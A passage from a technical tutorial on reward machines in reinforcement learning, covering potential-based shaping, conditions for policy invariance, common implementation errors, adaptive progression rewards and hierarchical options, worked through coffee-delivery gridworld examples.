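When distance is measured by the shortest path, visiting A doesn't reduce it and visiting C reduces it by one, so the potential favours the route through C. But on the 16 × 16 map, obstacles make that route much longer than the one through A and B. Agents with this potential did worse than agents with no shaping, which treated the two routes alike until they completed one. Value iteration has the same flaw, since it assigns 0.9 to both q₀ and q₁. Using the longest path would give some credit for visiting A, but twice as much for visiting C.

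An automaton can also contain edges that the environment never triggers. If a machine has an edge for collecting coffee and mail in the same step, both constructions count it as a shortcut, even when no cell holds both items.

### Adding distances on the map

Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring distance in the environment. Their automata have conditions such as x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4 on the edges, so each edge corresponds to a known region of the map. For a given cell and automaton state, they look at each edge that makes progress and add the distance from the cell to that edge's region to the distances between the regions that remain after it. They then take the smallest total. The shaping reward for a step is the amount by which this smallest total falls.

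Suppose the coffee is 3 cells away and the office is 7 cells from the coffee. The total distance is 10, and a step towards the coffee reduces it to 9, so the agent receives a shaping reward of 1. If it steps back, it loses 1. Unlike the potentials over machine states, this potential guides the agent within each stage of the task.

The method requires the locations of the regions and a way to measure distances between them, which a table of edges alone doesn't provide. It also ignores obstacles, so an agent that has to walk around one may lose shaping reward on the way, even when it's taking the best route. In the task with two routes, the potential favoured both equally because it didn't include the obstacles, but it still kept the agent from settling on the longer one.

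Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use similar information to compare pairs of trajectories. They score each trajectory by the number of subgoals it completes in the right order, minus a small multiple of the distance to the next one. A reward model learns from many of these comparisons, and the agent trains on the model's output. They stress that the score only determines which trajectory is better and that they never add it to the reward, so the designer doesn't have to choose exact numbers for it. But the learned reward replaces the original one, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply. Their guarantee of a near-optimal policy assumes that the comparisons agree with the true objective and that the model learns them accurately.

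*RECREG* (2026) applies shortest-path potentials to safety, using automata whose accepting state marks behaviour the agent should avoid. It uses breadth-first search to count the edges from each automaton state back to the initial state, and takes that count as the state's value. This is meant to give higher values to states closer to a violation and penalise the agent for approaching them. However, a state one edge from a violation may also be one edge from the initial state, and would then get a low value. In the reported experiments, this shaping slightly destabilised learning.

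## Checking that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because its rewards cancel over an episode. The return gains each product state's potential when the agent enters that state and loses it when the agent leaves. Several common implementation choices break this cancellation, and some make waiting forever or failing on purpose more rewarding than completing the task.

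### The proof

Suppose an episode passes through the product states x₀, x₁, …, x_T and earns a return G under the machine's own rewards. With shaping, the return is

Σ γᵗ [ r_t + γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t) ]

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The positive shaping terms are γΦ(x₁), γ²Φ(x₂), and so on up to γ^T Φ(x_T). The negative ones are Φ(x₀), γΦ(x₁), and so on up to γ^(T−1) Φ(x_{T−1}). All but two of them cancel:

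shaped return = G + γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

If x_T is terminal, its potential is 0. If the episode never ends, γ^T shrinks towards 0 as T grows. In both cases the shaped return is G − Φ(x₀). The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and their ranking stays the same. In a random environment the identity holds for each possible episode, so it also holds on average. Starting the sum at state x with action a gives optimal values of q(x, a) − Φ(x), which rank the actions in each state as before.

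The proof needs these conditions:

- The learner discounts its return with the same γ that appears in the shaping formula.
- The potential is 0 wherever the return stops.
- The potential is bounded, and either γ is below 1 or every episode is certain to end.
- A state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived.
- The agent receives the negative shaping rewards as well as the positive ones.

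*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves that, without assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based bonus may make a suboptimal policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies. A bonus that isn't potential-based can therefore be safe in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that it is.

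### Potentials on terminal states

Suppose an episode can end on the first step with a reward of 1 or on the second step with a reward of 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 1 and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the later ending is better. If both endings have a potential of 10 and the starting state has a potential of 0, the term γ^T Φ(x_T) adds 9 to the first return and 8.1 to the second. The totals are then 10 and 9.45, so the agent chooses the worse ending.

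Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the requirement as equal potentials for all terminal states. The example shows that equal potentials can still change the optimal policy when γ is below 1, because a positive potential favours whichever ending comes sooner. Their own potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged because every terminal state has potential 0.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of two endings with unequal potentials. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

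Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final step, and he explains that this doesn't work because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state uncancelled. In the coffee task with Φ(u₁) = −1, delivering at once would earn 1. Waiting first would earn 0.1 per step and then the delivery reward, for a discounted total that is also 1 however long the agent waits. Even waiting forever would earn 1, so the agent has no reason to deliver.

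The error is harmless in one common case. Suppose the machine pays R once, on success, and nothing otherwise. If success has a potential of c and every failure has a potential of 0, a success on step T contributes

γ^(T−1) R + γ^T c = γ^(T−1) (R + γc)

This is the original return multiplied by a constant. As long as R + γc is positive, the best policy stays the same.

The edge-count potential that Balakrishnan and colleagues restate gives the accepting state a potential of 1, which fits this case, but failure states are a problem. If a state with no path to acceptance counts as d_max edges away, the coffee machine's failure state has a potential of −κ/2, or −0.5 when κ = 1.

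An agent carrying coffee can take two routes to the office. The short route takes two steps, but the second step has a 17% chance of breaking a decoration. The long route takes four steps and always works. The table leaves out −Φ(x₀), which is the same for both routes.

| Terminal potentials | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.747 | 0.729 |
| Success 1, failure 0 | 1.419 | 1.385 |
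| Success 1, failure −0.5 | 1.350 | 1.385 |

The first two rows agree, but the negative potential for failure acts as a penalty and makes the agent too cautious. Setting every terminal potential to 0 in the code fixes this, whatever value the distance formula gives.

### A different discount in the learner

The potentials −0.9 and −1 for the coffee task come from solving the machine with γ = 0.9. Suppose a wrapper also uses 0.9 in the shaping formula, but the agent learns with γ = 0.99. Waiting in u₁ still earns 0.1 per step, and delivering still earns 2. But at a discount of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so the optimal policy is now to hold the coffee and never deliver it.

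With the positive sign, the same mistake makes the agent give up on reaching the office. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step it waits and −1 for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode. If the office is at least 12 steps away, the agent loses more than 1 by walking there, so an agent next to a decoration does best to break it.

In general, if the discount is γₛ in the formula and γ in the learner, each step adds an uncancelled reward of (γₛ − γ)Φ(next state). Only the discount in the formula has to match the learner's. The designer can keep the potentials −0.9 and −1 and put 0.99 into the formula. Waiting in u₁ then earns 0.01 per step, or 1 in total, which is less than the 2 for delivering.

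### Time limits

Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. If the learner treats this cut-off as termination but the last state's potential isn't set to zero, the return includes an extra term, γ^T Φ(x_T).

Suppose the limit is 20 steps, γ = 0.99 and Φ(u₁) = −1. An agent with coffee can follow a slippery route that delivers on step 20 with a probability of 40% and otherwise runs out of time. Its expected return is 0.4 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.33. The cut-off adds −0.6 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.49, which brings the total to −0.16. Breaking a decoration gives a total of 0, so the agent prefers to break one. If Φ(u₁) = 1 instead, still holding the coffee at the cut-off adds about 0.82. The agent would then rather wait than try a route that delivers on step 20 with a probability of 80% and otherwise breaks a decoration.

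The right correction depends on why the time limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, Grześ's rule applies, so the potential is 0 in the state where a trajectory stops, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other trajectories. The agent should then also observe the remaining time, because the same cell is worth less on step 19 than on step 2.

If the limit only restarts training, the real task continues beyond it. The learner should then treat the last step like any other, with the usual potential and the target r′ + γ max q(x_T, a′). The learned value of x_T already contains −Φ(x_T), which cancels the extra term. Setting the final potential to zero while using this target would leave an error of −γ^T Φ(x_T).

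Planning is an exception, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs a nonzero potential where it stops, to represent the rewards beyond that point. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that shaping then preserves the best policy only as the look-ahead grows without limit. A related condition applies to R-Max, which treats unfamiliar states as endings. Asmuth and colleagues, whom Grześ also cites, argue that R-Max's optimistic exploration still works under shaping if the potential is never below the optimal value. The coffee potentials meet this condition with the positive sign but not with the negative one.

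### Bonuses for progress

Many designers reward progress without penalizing its loss. The earlier bonus of 0.5 for each visit to a coffee cell had this fault, and so does a bonus of 0.5 for each pick-up if the agent can put its coffee down again. Picking up the coffee and putting it down forever yields a return of about 2.63, while picking it up and delivering it on the next step yields 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

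A potential of 0.5 for holding coffee and 0 otherwise gives similar encouragement without the loop. Picking up the coffee adds a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and putting it down subtracts 0.5, which discounts to 0.45, so the cycle adds nothing. Picking up the coffee and delivering it gives a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm added an intuitive reward signal for an agent learning to ride a bicycle, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

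A bonus can change the optimal policy even after the cycles are removed, because a bonus that the agent can earn only once still favours policies that earn it early. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps away, with the office 20 steps beyond it, and another is 10 steps away, with the office 5 steps beyond it. With a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.9, using the nearer machine gives a return of 0.9²¹, or about 0.11, without the bonus, and using the farther one gives 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23.

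Under the published edge-count reward with κ = 1, the agent instead earns 0.5 for fetching coffee and 0.5 for delivering it. The discounted return is about 0.50 with the nearer coffee and 0.31 with the farther one, so the agent goes to the nearer coffee, even though that route takes longer overall. The formula leaves out γ, which is equivalent to shaping with a discount of 1 while the learner uses 0.9.

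### Progression rewards and adaptive distances

Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, build their rewards from this kind of bonus. They define the length of an automaton edge as

log₂(number of possible event sets / number that trigger the edge)

and the distance d(q) as the length of the shortest path from q to acceptance. Their progression reward pays max(0, d(q) − d(q′)) for a transition from q to q′, provided no path leads back from q′ to q. This condition rules out loops like the one with the coffee.

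In the example, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. The distance to completion is 2 at the start, 1 after the robot collects either flag, and 0 once it has both. A failed run is given a distance of 15. The starting distance of 2 comes from an edge for collecting both flags in one step, which can't happen on this map.

The next table compares three policies at γ = 0.9. The first column of returns assumes a reward of 1 for completion, and the other columns give the values Kwon and colleagues report. The hybrid reward multiplies progression by 0.9 and subtracts 0.1 × d(q) for every step that leaves the automaton state unchanged.

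| Policy | Completion only | Progression | Hybrid | Adaptive progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | 0 | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue after 20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 |
| Yellow flag after 5 steps | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

The progression reward favours the policy that never completes the task, because it collects its first flag sooner. The hybrid reward favours running straight into the yellow flag, because that ends the penalties. Using the same distances to define a potential, such as Φ = 2 − d, with Φ set to 0 at every ending and at the time limit, would make the returns match the completion-only column exactly.

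Kwon and colleagues recognise both failures and attribute them to distances that don't reflect how hard each edge is in the environment. They therefore change the distances during training. After every N episodes, the program checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is too low, the program takes the smallest distance to acceptance that the agent has reached and adds a constant θ to the distance of every automaton state at least that far from acceptance. This raises the reward for getting closer to acceptance than the agent has so far.

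If θ = 100 and the agent has learned to collect one flag, the reward for the second flag rises from 1 to 101 while the reward for the first stays at 1. Completing the task is then clearly best, and the first flag's reward is too small to influence the route much.

The outcome depends on the order of the updates. If the first update comes before the agent has collected any flag, the first flag's reward also rises to 101. After the next update both flags have a reward of 101, and the policy that collects only the blue flag is again best, with a discounted return of about 39.1 against 34.4 for collecting both. One more update raises the second flag's reward to 201, which makes collecting both flags best, at about 47.9 against 39.1. The updates stop once the success rate is high enough, so nothing corrects a policy that completes the task by a slow route.

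The theorem guarantees that, after finitely many updates with a large enough θ, some optimal policy under the new reward makes the best possible progress through the automaton. Progress means the closest level to acceptance that the policy can reach, so a policy that succeeds 1% of the time counts the same as one that always succeeds. The theorem doesn't cover the discounted return under the original reward.

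Kwon and colleagues give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because they want the agent to complete as much of a task as it can, even when the whole task is impossible. If the blue flag is missing, every policy earns 0 under the completion-only reward, so all policies are optimal, and shaping that preserves the optimum can't favour collecting the orange flag. They also object that potential-based shaping treats good and bad endings alike. This is true of the shaping reward, but the machine's own reward still differs between the endings when success is possible.

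They compared their rewards with QRM, CRM and HRM, all three with potential-based shaping. They ran 10 trials per method in an office, a taxi world, the water world and the cheetah task. Each environment had a deterministic, a noisy and an impossible version, such as an office that the agent can't enter. Their methods generally reached higher returns and success rates sooner, and the adaptive hybrid reward did best overall.

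The evaluation gave a point for each subgoal, which matches the reward the paper's agents trained on. In the impossible tasks, the baselines trained on a completion reward they could never receive, so the comparison there mostly reflects the different objectives. The success rates in the possible tasks are better evidence of faster learning.

QRM and CRM did better than Kwon and colleagues' agent in the noisy office. They suggest that the agent settled on the nearer coffee, which made the rest of the route longer. This is the same error as in the example with two coffee machines, and the adaptive updates don't necessarily remove it.

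A designer who values partial completion could instead add rewards for it to the reward machine. Kwon and colleagues tried this by adding a reward of 1 for each intermediate stage, and QRM, CRM and HRM all performed worse in the office and taxi worlds. They suspect this happened because shaping gave positive rewards for breaking rules, so a different sign or starting value would be worth testing before ruling out partial rewards.

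### Potentials that change during learning

The potential can change during training without breaking the proof, as long as the shaping reward uses the same value for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent next leaves it. Jiang and colleagues credit Devlin and Kudenko with extending shaping to time-varying potentials in 2012, and Grześ notes that the rule about the ends of episodes applies to these potentials too.

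Suppose the program raises Φ(u₁) from 0.5 to 2 while the agent is holding coffee. The agent received 0.9 × 0.5 on arrival but loses 2 on departure. If it picked up the coffee on its first step, the uncancelled part is 0.9 × (0.5 − 2) = −1.35, a penalty larger than the reward for a delivery. The program can avoid this by changing potentials only between episodes, or by storing the potential used on arrival and subtracting it on departure.

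Q-values learned before a change in the potential cause a separate, temporary problem. If Φ(u₁) rises by 1, the correct Q-value for every action in u₁ falls by 1, but Q-learning lowers a Q-value only when the agent tries that action again. Until then, the actions it has retried look worse than the others. In a table, the program can subtract the change from all the Q-values for u₁ at once. With a replay buffer, it should store the machine's own reward and compute the shaping reward when it draws each sample, because stored shaping rewards would mix old and new potentials.

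### Potentials that depend on visited states

*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses a potential that depends on which automaton states the agent has visited. The tasks are written in LTL, such as visiting three regions in order while avoiding obstacles. The reward in an accepting state is 0.01. The discount is 0.99 in accepting states and 0.9999 elsewhere, and the shaping formula correctly uses the discount of the current state. The potential is η × 0.01 for automaton states not yet visited in the current round and 0 for the rest.

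Cai and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem for the claim that this shaping preserves the optimal policies, but their worked example doesn't fit the theorem. With η = 1, the step from the initial automaton state q₀ to q₁ earns a bonus of 0.9999 × 0.01, and so does the next step, from q₁ to q₂. Under the theorem, the second step would also subtract q₁'s potential of 0.01, leaving almost nothing. In the example, that potential has already dropped to 0 because q₁ counts as visited, so the agent keeps the bonus.

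The effect is small with these numbers. A run that keeps visiting accepting states has a return close to 1, so an extra bonus of 0.01 can offset a detour of about 100 steps or a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of success. If all successful runs pass through the same automaton states, as in the task with three regions, they collect the same bonuses. The bonus matters more when the automaton has several routes or the designer chooses a large η.

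Their product state also omits the record of visited automaton states, so the same transition can earn different shaping rewards depending on the past, which makes the reward non-Markovian again. Adding the record to the state solves this, and a potential such as 0.01 times the number of visited automaton states would then satisfy the theorem. However, if the record covers five automaton states, there can be up to 32 times as many states.

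Exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, have the same weakness. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for converting these bonuses into a potential-based form that preserves the set of optimal policies. In two gridworlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the method kept the agent from converging to a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

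### Continuing tasks with average reward

When the objective is the average reward per step, the shaping reward for moving from x to x′ is Φ(x′) − Φ(x). Over n steps, these rewards add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is bounded, this sum divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so shaping doesn't change any policy's average reward.

The shaping formula must leave out the discount even if the potentials come from a discounted calculation. Take the earlier machine that gives a reward of 1 per lap, with values of about 4.74 at the start and 5.26 halfway. If the potentials are the negatives of these values and the formula still includes the discount of 0.9, every step adds a tenth of the next state's value. Waiting halfway then earns about 0.526 per step, while running laps of L steps, with half the time in each machine state, earns an average of 0.5 + 1/L per step. If a lap takes more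 than 38 steps, the agent gets more reward by waiting than by running laps.

Jiang and colleagues prove a result for potentials that also depend on the action. The shaping reward is Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a), where a* is the best next action under the original reward. The agent learns the original values minus Φ(s, a). Because Φ differs between actions, the action with the highest learned value may not be the best one, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing. The agent doesn't know a* in advance, so in practice it uses its current estimate.

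The potential comes from advice written in temporal logic, such as "always stay in the kitchen". Actions that can't lead to a violation have a high potential, and all others have a lower one. One experiment used this advice with a cleaning robot and compared three methods over 100 runs: shaping, learning without advice, and a shield that blocks actions that go against the advice.

When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot performed well from the start and the shaped robot soon caught up. When part of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot never found the rewards there. The shaped robot learned to clean both areas and still did better early on than the robot without advice. Wrong advice didn't stop the shaped robot from finding the better policy, as the theorem predicts.

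### A checklist

1. Record episodes from a random policy and add up the shaping rewards alone, using the learner's own γ. For every episode that ends, the sum should be −Φ(first state), apart from rounding.
2. Repeat this for each kind of ending: success, each type of failure, terminal environment states and the step limit. If learning continues past the limit, the sum should be γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).
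3. Find a stretch of k steps that returns to the same product state. Its discounted shaping rewards should add up to (γᵏ − 1)Φ(that state).
4. Make the shaping formula and the learner read γ from the same variable. For average reward, use 1 in the formula.
5. Turn off reward clipping. With Φ = −v and γ = 0.9, clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 cuts a delivery from 2 to 1. Delivering, breaking a decoration and waiting forever in u₁ are then all worth 1.
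6. If the potential changes or depends on the past, log the number added on each arrival and the number subtracted on the next departure. They should be equal before discounting.
7. On a small map, compute the best policy with and without shaping and evaluate both under the machine's own reward. Use that reward for learning curves too, since shaped returns with different potentials aren't comparable.

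## Learning one option for each edge of the machine

Counterfactual updates and correct potential-based shaping do not change the optimal policy. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) gives up this guarantee to make learning easier. The agent learns a separate option for each edge of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses which edge to take next. In the coffee task, one option fetches coffee and another takes it to the office. Each option only has to learn a short route, but it ignores what the agent has to do afterwards.

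### The procedure

Toro Icarte and colleagues define one option ⟨u, w⟩ for each pair of machine states with an edge from u to w, including when u and w are the same state. The option can start in any environment state while the machine is in u. It stops when the machine leaves u, for w or any other state, or when the environment reaches a terminal state. The machine stays in u while the option runs, so the option's policy depends only on the environment state.

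Each option has its own reward:

| What the step does to the machine | Reward for option ⟨u, w⟩ |
|---|---|
| It stays in u | The machine's own reward |
| It moves to w | The machine's own reward + r⁺ |
| It moves to some other state | The machine's own reward + r⁻ |

The designer chooses the bonus r⁺ and the penalty r⁻, which were 1 and 0 in the gridworld experiments. An option for an edge from a state to itself receives only the machine's own reward.

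The agent repeats these steps:

1. If no option is running, choose a target w from the higher policy's entries q(s, u, w) and store s as the starting state s₀.
2. Choose an action a from the running option's own table.
3. Take the action, observe s′, and compute the label, the machine's reward and its next state.
4. For every option ⟨ū, w̄⟩, compute where the machine would have gone from ū, and update that option's entry for (s, a).
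5. If the real machine state has changed or s′ is terminal, end the running option and update the higher policy.

Step 4 is a counterfactual update, so it needs the same two conditions as CRM. A single environment step trains all the options. The target is the option's reward ρ plus γ times the highest entry for s′ in the same option's table. If the machine would have left ū, or if s′ is terminal, the target is ρ alone.

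The higher policy learns only when an option ends. If the option took T steps and the machine's own rewards were r₀, r₁ and so on, the update is

q(s₀, u, w) ← q(s₀, u, w) + α [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1) + γ^T max q(s′, u′, w′) − q(s₀, u, w) ]

The maximum is over the edges leaving the new machine state u′, and it is omitted if s′ or u′ is terminal. The bonus r⁺ doesn't appear here, so the higher policy is trained on the original objective with the options it has.

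Two details of the published description can mislead an implementer. The pseudocode uses s in the higher policy's update but overwrites s at every step, so a literal copy would update the entry for the last state before the option ended. The formula for the option's reward also adds the penalty r⁻ on steps that keep the machine in u, although according to the text the penalty applies only when the machine moves to a wrong state. The researchers' code, *rm_environment.py*, applies the penalty only when an option ends without reaching its target.

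The two versions agree when r⁻ = 0. If r⁻ = −1 and γ = 0.9, the formula taken literally would give a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09 for fetching coffee three steps away. Breaking a decoration in the next cell would give a higher return, −1, so the option would learn to break the decoration.

### Which options to leave out

The reward machine for the coffee task has six edges and so six options. Two are for staying in the same machine state, and two are for breaking decorations, which leads to a bad terminal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave out both kinds because no optimal high-level policy in their domains would need them. This leaves one option in each machine state. In the task of delivering both coffee and mail, leaving out the self-loops reduces nine options to five.

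Leaving out an option is safe only if the best policy never uses it. For example, if a machine rewards the agent for every step it spends guarding a door, the task is to keep taking the self-loop, so the self-loop needs an option. The machine's rewards also affect the other options in that state. If waiting gives a reward of 0.2 per step at γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 2, so an option with r⁺ = 1 never learns to leave.

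The code also skips updates for options whose machine state could not have followed from the previous step. For example, the machine can't be in u₀ after a step onto a coffee cell, so the next step doesn't train the coffee option.

This decomposition speeds up learning in two ways. The coffee option earns its bonus the first time the agent reaches any coffee, long before the first delivery. The higher policy makes only two decisions per delivery, so two updates to that policy can carry the reward back to the start, however long the walk is.

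### Two coffee machines on one edge

Suppose the office floor has two coffee machines, and either one triggers the coffee event. With γ = 0.9, the two routes compare as follows:

| | Nearer coffee machine | Farther coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start to the coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the coffee to the office | 10 | 4 |
| Coffee option's return, with r⁺ = 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
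| Discounted value of the delivery | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

The coffee option goes to the nearer coffee machine, so the delivery takes 13 steps instead of 9. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it multiplies both returns by the same number. More training doesn't help either, since the option is already optimal for its own reward.

The higher policy can't correct the choice of coffee machine, because reaching either one takes the same edge, from u₀ to u₁. Its estimate of 0.28 for the value of this edge is correct, but it has no other useful edge to compare it with. In HRM, the target for the step onto the coffee is 1 at both machines. CRM can distinguish the machines because its target is 0.9 times the value of that cell in u₁, which is higher at the farther machine.

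Separate successor states solve the problem. If the labelling function reports "coffee A" for the nearer machine and "coffee B" for the farther one, the reward machine can move from u₀ to u_A or to u_B. The higher policy then compares two options:

- Option ⟨u₀, u_A⟩ takes 3 steps and ends in a product state worth 0.9⁹, so its value is 0.9³ × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.28.
- Option ⟨u₀, u_B⟩ takes 5 steps and ends in a product state worth 0.9³, so its value is 0.9⁵ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.43.

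It chooses the second, and the delivery takes 9 steps. But u_A and u_B lead to the same future rewards, so the designer has to prevent any program that simplifies the automaton from merging them again.

This remedy works for a handful of locations, but a coffee bar 30 cells long would need 30 machine states. In the cheetah robot's lap task, the robot's speed at each turning point matters, and no small set of machine states can distinguish every speed. The options run at full speed to each turning point and overshoot it, while CRM learns to slow down beforehand.

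Committing to an option can also slow the agent down in a random environment. Suppose the agent's first step slides it next to coffee machine A or coffee machine B with equal probability. The other coffee machine is then 10 steps away, and the office is one step from either. An agent that can switch options after the slide always finishes in 3 steps. An agent committed to one of the two options needs 3 steps half the time and 12 the other half, or 7.5 on average.

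### Three meanings of "optimal"

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of optimality for hierarchical methods, drawing on definitions from Dietterich (2000). In the coffee example, a policy can be optimal in one of these senses but not in another.

A policy is optimal over all policies if nothing earns a higher expected return. Here that means the 9-step delivery.

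A hierarchy is recursively optimal if each policy in it is optimal given the policies below it. In the coffee task, the coffee and office options are each optimal for their own subtask, and the higher policy makes the best use of both. HRM is designed to learn such a hierarchy, which produces the 13-step delivery.

A higher policy is optimal given the options if no other way of choosing among them does better. This is the weakest of the three because it doesn't require the options themselves to be good. Choosing a badly trained coffee option that wandered for 20 steps would still be optimal if no other option led to the coffee.

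Researchers often call this last property hierarchical optimality, but Dietterich's definition is broader. He defines a hierarchically optimal policy as the best policy that the constraints of the hierarchy allow. The edges alone would allow the 9-step delivery, because a coffee option could take the agent to the farther machine, but the reward on which HRM trains that option rules this out.

### How fast the higher policy converges

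Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, prove how quickly Q-learning finds the best use of a fixed set of options in tasks that never end, where the objective is the average reward per step. They measure error as half the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the table of Q-values, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change any decision. After k iterations, the expected squared error is of order 1/k, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many iterations.

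The result covers two ways of learning, one that updates an option's entry after the option ends and one that updates it after every action. The first also requires estimating how long each option lasts, which adds to its bound a term proportional to the number of machine states. In the second bound, that number appears only in a logarithm. Both bounds also depend on how quickly repeated updates shrink the error, which the machine can affect.

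With average reward, one round of updates may not reduce the error at all. Saha and colleagues show that J successive rounds do reduce it, for some J no larger than the number of state-option pairs. Their algorithms therefore look J options or J actions ahead. In a patrol task on a 36-cell grid, the best compromise was J = 6 when updating after each option and J = 5 when updating after each action.

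The theorem has demanding conditions:

- Every iteration updates all pairs of product states and options, which requires a simulator that can start from any of them.
- Whatever the higher policy does, the process must settle into a single recurring set of states.
- The mean square of each option's duration must be finite. An option whose event can never happen doesn't end, so it breaks this condition.

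The theorem also requires the option policies to stay fixed. HRM trains its options and its higher policy at the same time, so the theorem applies to the higher policy only after the options have stopped changing.

The theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal among those that choose between the given options. Saha and colleagues say that optimality over all policies also requires each option to be optimal for its subtask, and they leave it to whoever supplies the options to ensure this. The coffee example shows that even options that are optimal for their subtasks don't guarantee an optimal overall policy. If the agent returns to the start after each delivery, a coffee option that is optimal for its subtask yields one delivery every 13 steps, or 0.077 deliveries per step. An option for the farther machine is worse at fetching coffee but yields 0.111 deliveries per step. In Saha and colleagues'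 office experiment, each of the two coffee locations has its own option, so the higher policy can choose between them.

### Shaping inside an option

In the gridworlds of Toro Icarte and colleagues, potential-based shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse. They write that they aren't certain why. A likely reason is that an option ends in the middle of the task, where the potential isn't zero.

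The following calculation assumes that the options receive the shaped reward, which the published code supports. For each option, *rm_environment.py* adds r⁺ to the shaped machine reward and treats the training sample as terminal once the machine state changes.

With γ = 0.9, r⁺ = 1 and the potentials Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1, an option that fetches coffee in T steps receives a total discounted shaping reward of 0.9^T × Φ(u₁) − Φ(u₀), or 0.9 − 0.9^T. In a full episode, later shaping rewards would cancel the 0.9^T × Φ(u₁) term, but the option ends before receiving them.

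| What the option does | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches coffee in T steps | 0.9^(T−1) | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^(T−1) |
| Waits forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 |

Fetching coffee is still best, but its advantage over waiting falls to a tenth of what it was, from 0.81 to 0.081 when the coffee is three steps away. The office option is unaffected because it ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0.

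The smaller advantage matters because the initial entries of 2 did not shrink in proportion. By Wiewiora's theorem on initial values, the shaped coffee option learns exactly like an unshaped one whose entries start at 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and whose reward for fetching coffee is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The entries therefore start at 11 times the reward instead of twice. With a learning rate of 1, entries again fall by about 10% per round, so they take about 23 rounds to reach the level of the reward with shaping and 7 without.

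The calculation also predicts that the effect depends on r⁺. With r⁺ = 10, shaping only lowers the reward for fetching coffee from 10 to 9.1. With r⁺ below 0.9, the shaped reward is negative, and the option learns to wait forever. Toro Icarte and colleagues also report that shaping slightly improved HRM for certain combinations of r⁺ and initial values, which fits this prediction.

This explanation could be tested directly by setting the successor's potential to 0 whenever an option ends, but only in that option's own update. The higher policy can keep the ordinary shaping because its target includes the value of what follows. The 2022 results don't include this experiment. The explanation also probably doesn't account for the water world results, where shaping lowered the performance of every method in the multitask test.

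The fixed bonus r⁺ is the deeper problem, because the reward for ending an option should depend on where the option ends. If the coffee option received 0.9 times the value of the product state it reached, its return would be 0.28 at the nearer machine and 0.43 at the farther one, so it would correctly choose the farther one. Three published methods add some of this information about end states to the hierarchy.

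### One option per place

The logical options framework of Araki and colleagues uses one option for each subgoal instead of one for each edge. Each subgoal must be true in exactly one environment state, and its option learns to reach that state from anywhere. Delivering coffee and mail takes three options, for coffee, mail and office. HRM learns five for the same task because it trains separate coffee options for before and after the mail is collected, and likewise two mail options.

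The agent records two numbers for each option o and starting state s: the expected reward R(s) on the way and the expected discount γᵏ over its k steps. It then plans over the automaton by repeating

Q(f, s, o) = w(f) R(s) + E[γᵏ] max Q(f′, s_o, o′)

Here f is the automaton state, w(f) is a positive weight the designer gives it, s_o is the only state where the subgoal is true, and f′ is the automaton state that follows. Planning needs no new experience, so the agent can reuse its options for a new task. In the experiments, planning took 10 to 50 rounds.

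The two coffee machines are separate subgoals here. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the planner compares 3 + 10 steps with 5 + 4 steps and chooses the farther machine. Araki and colleagues use a similar example, in which a parent must either collect a child or buy groceries before going home. A greedy planner picks the nearer errand and makes the longer trip.

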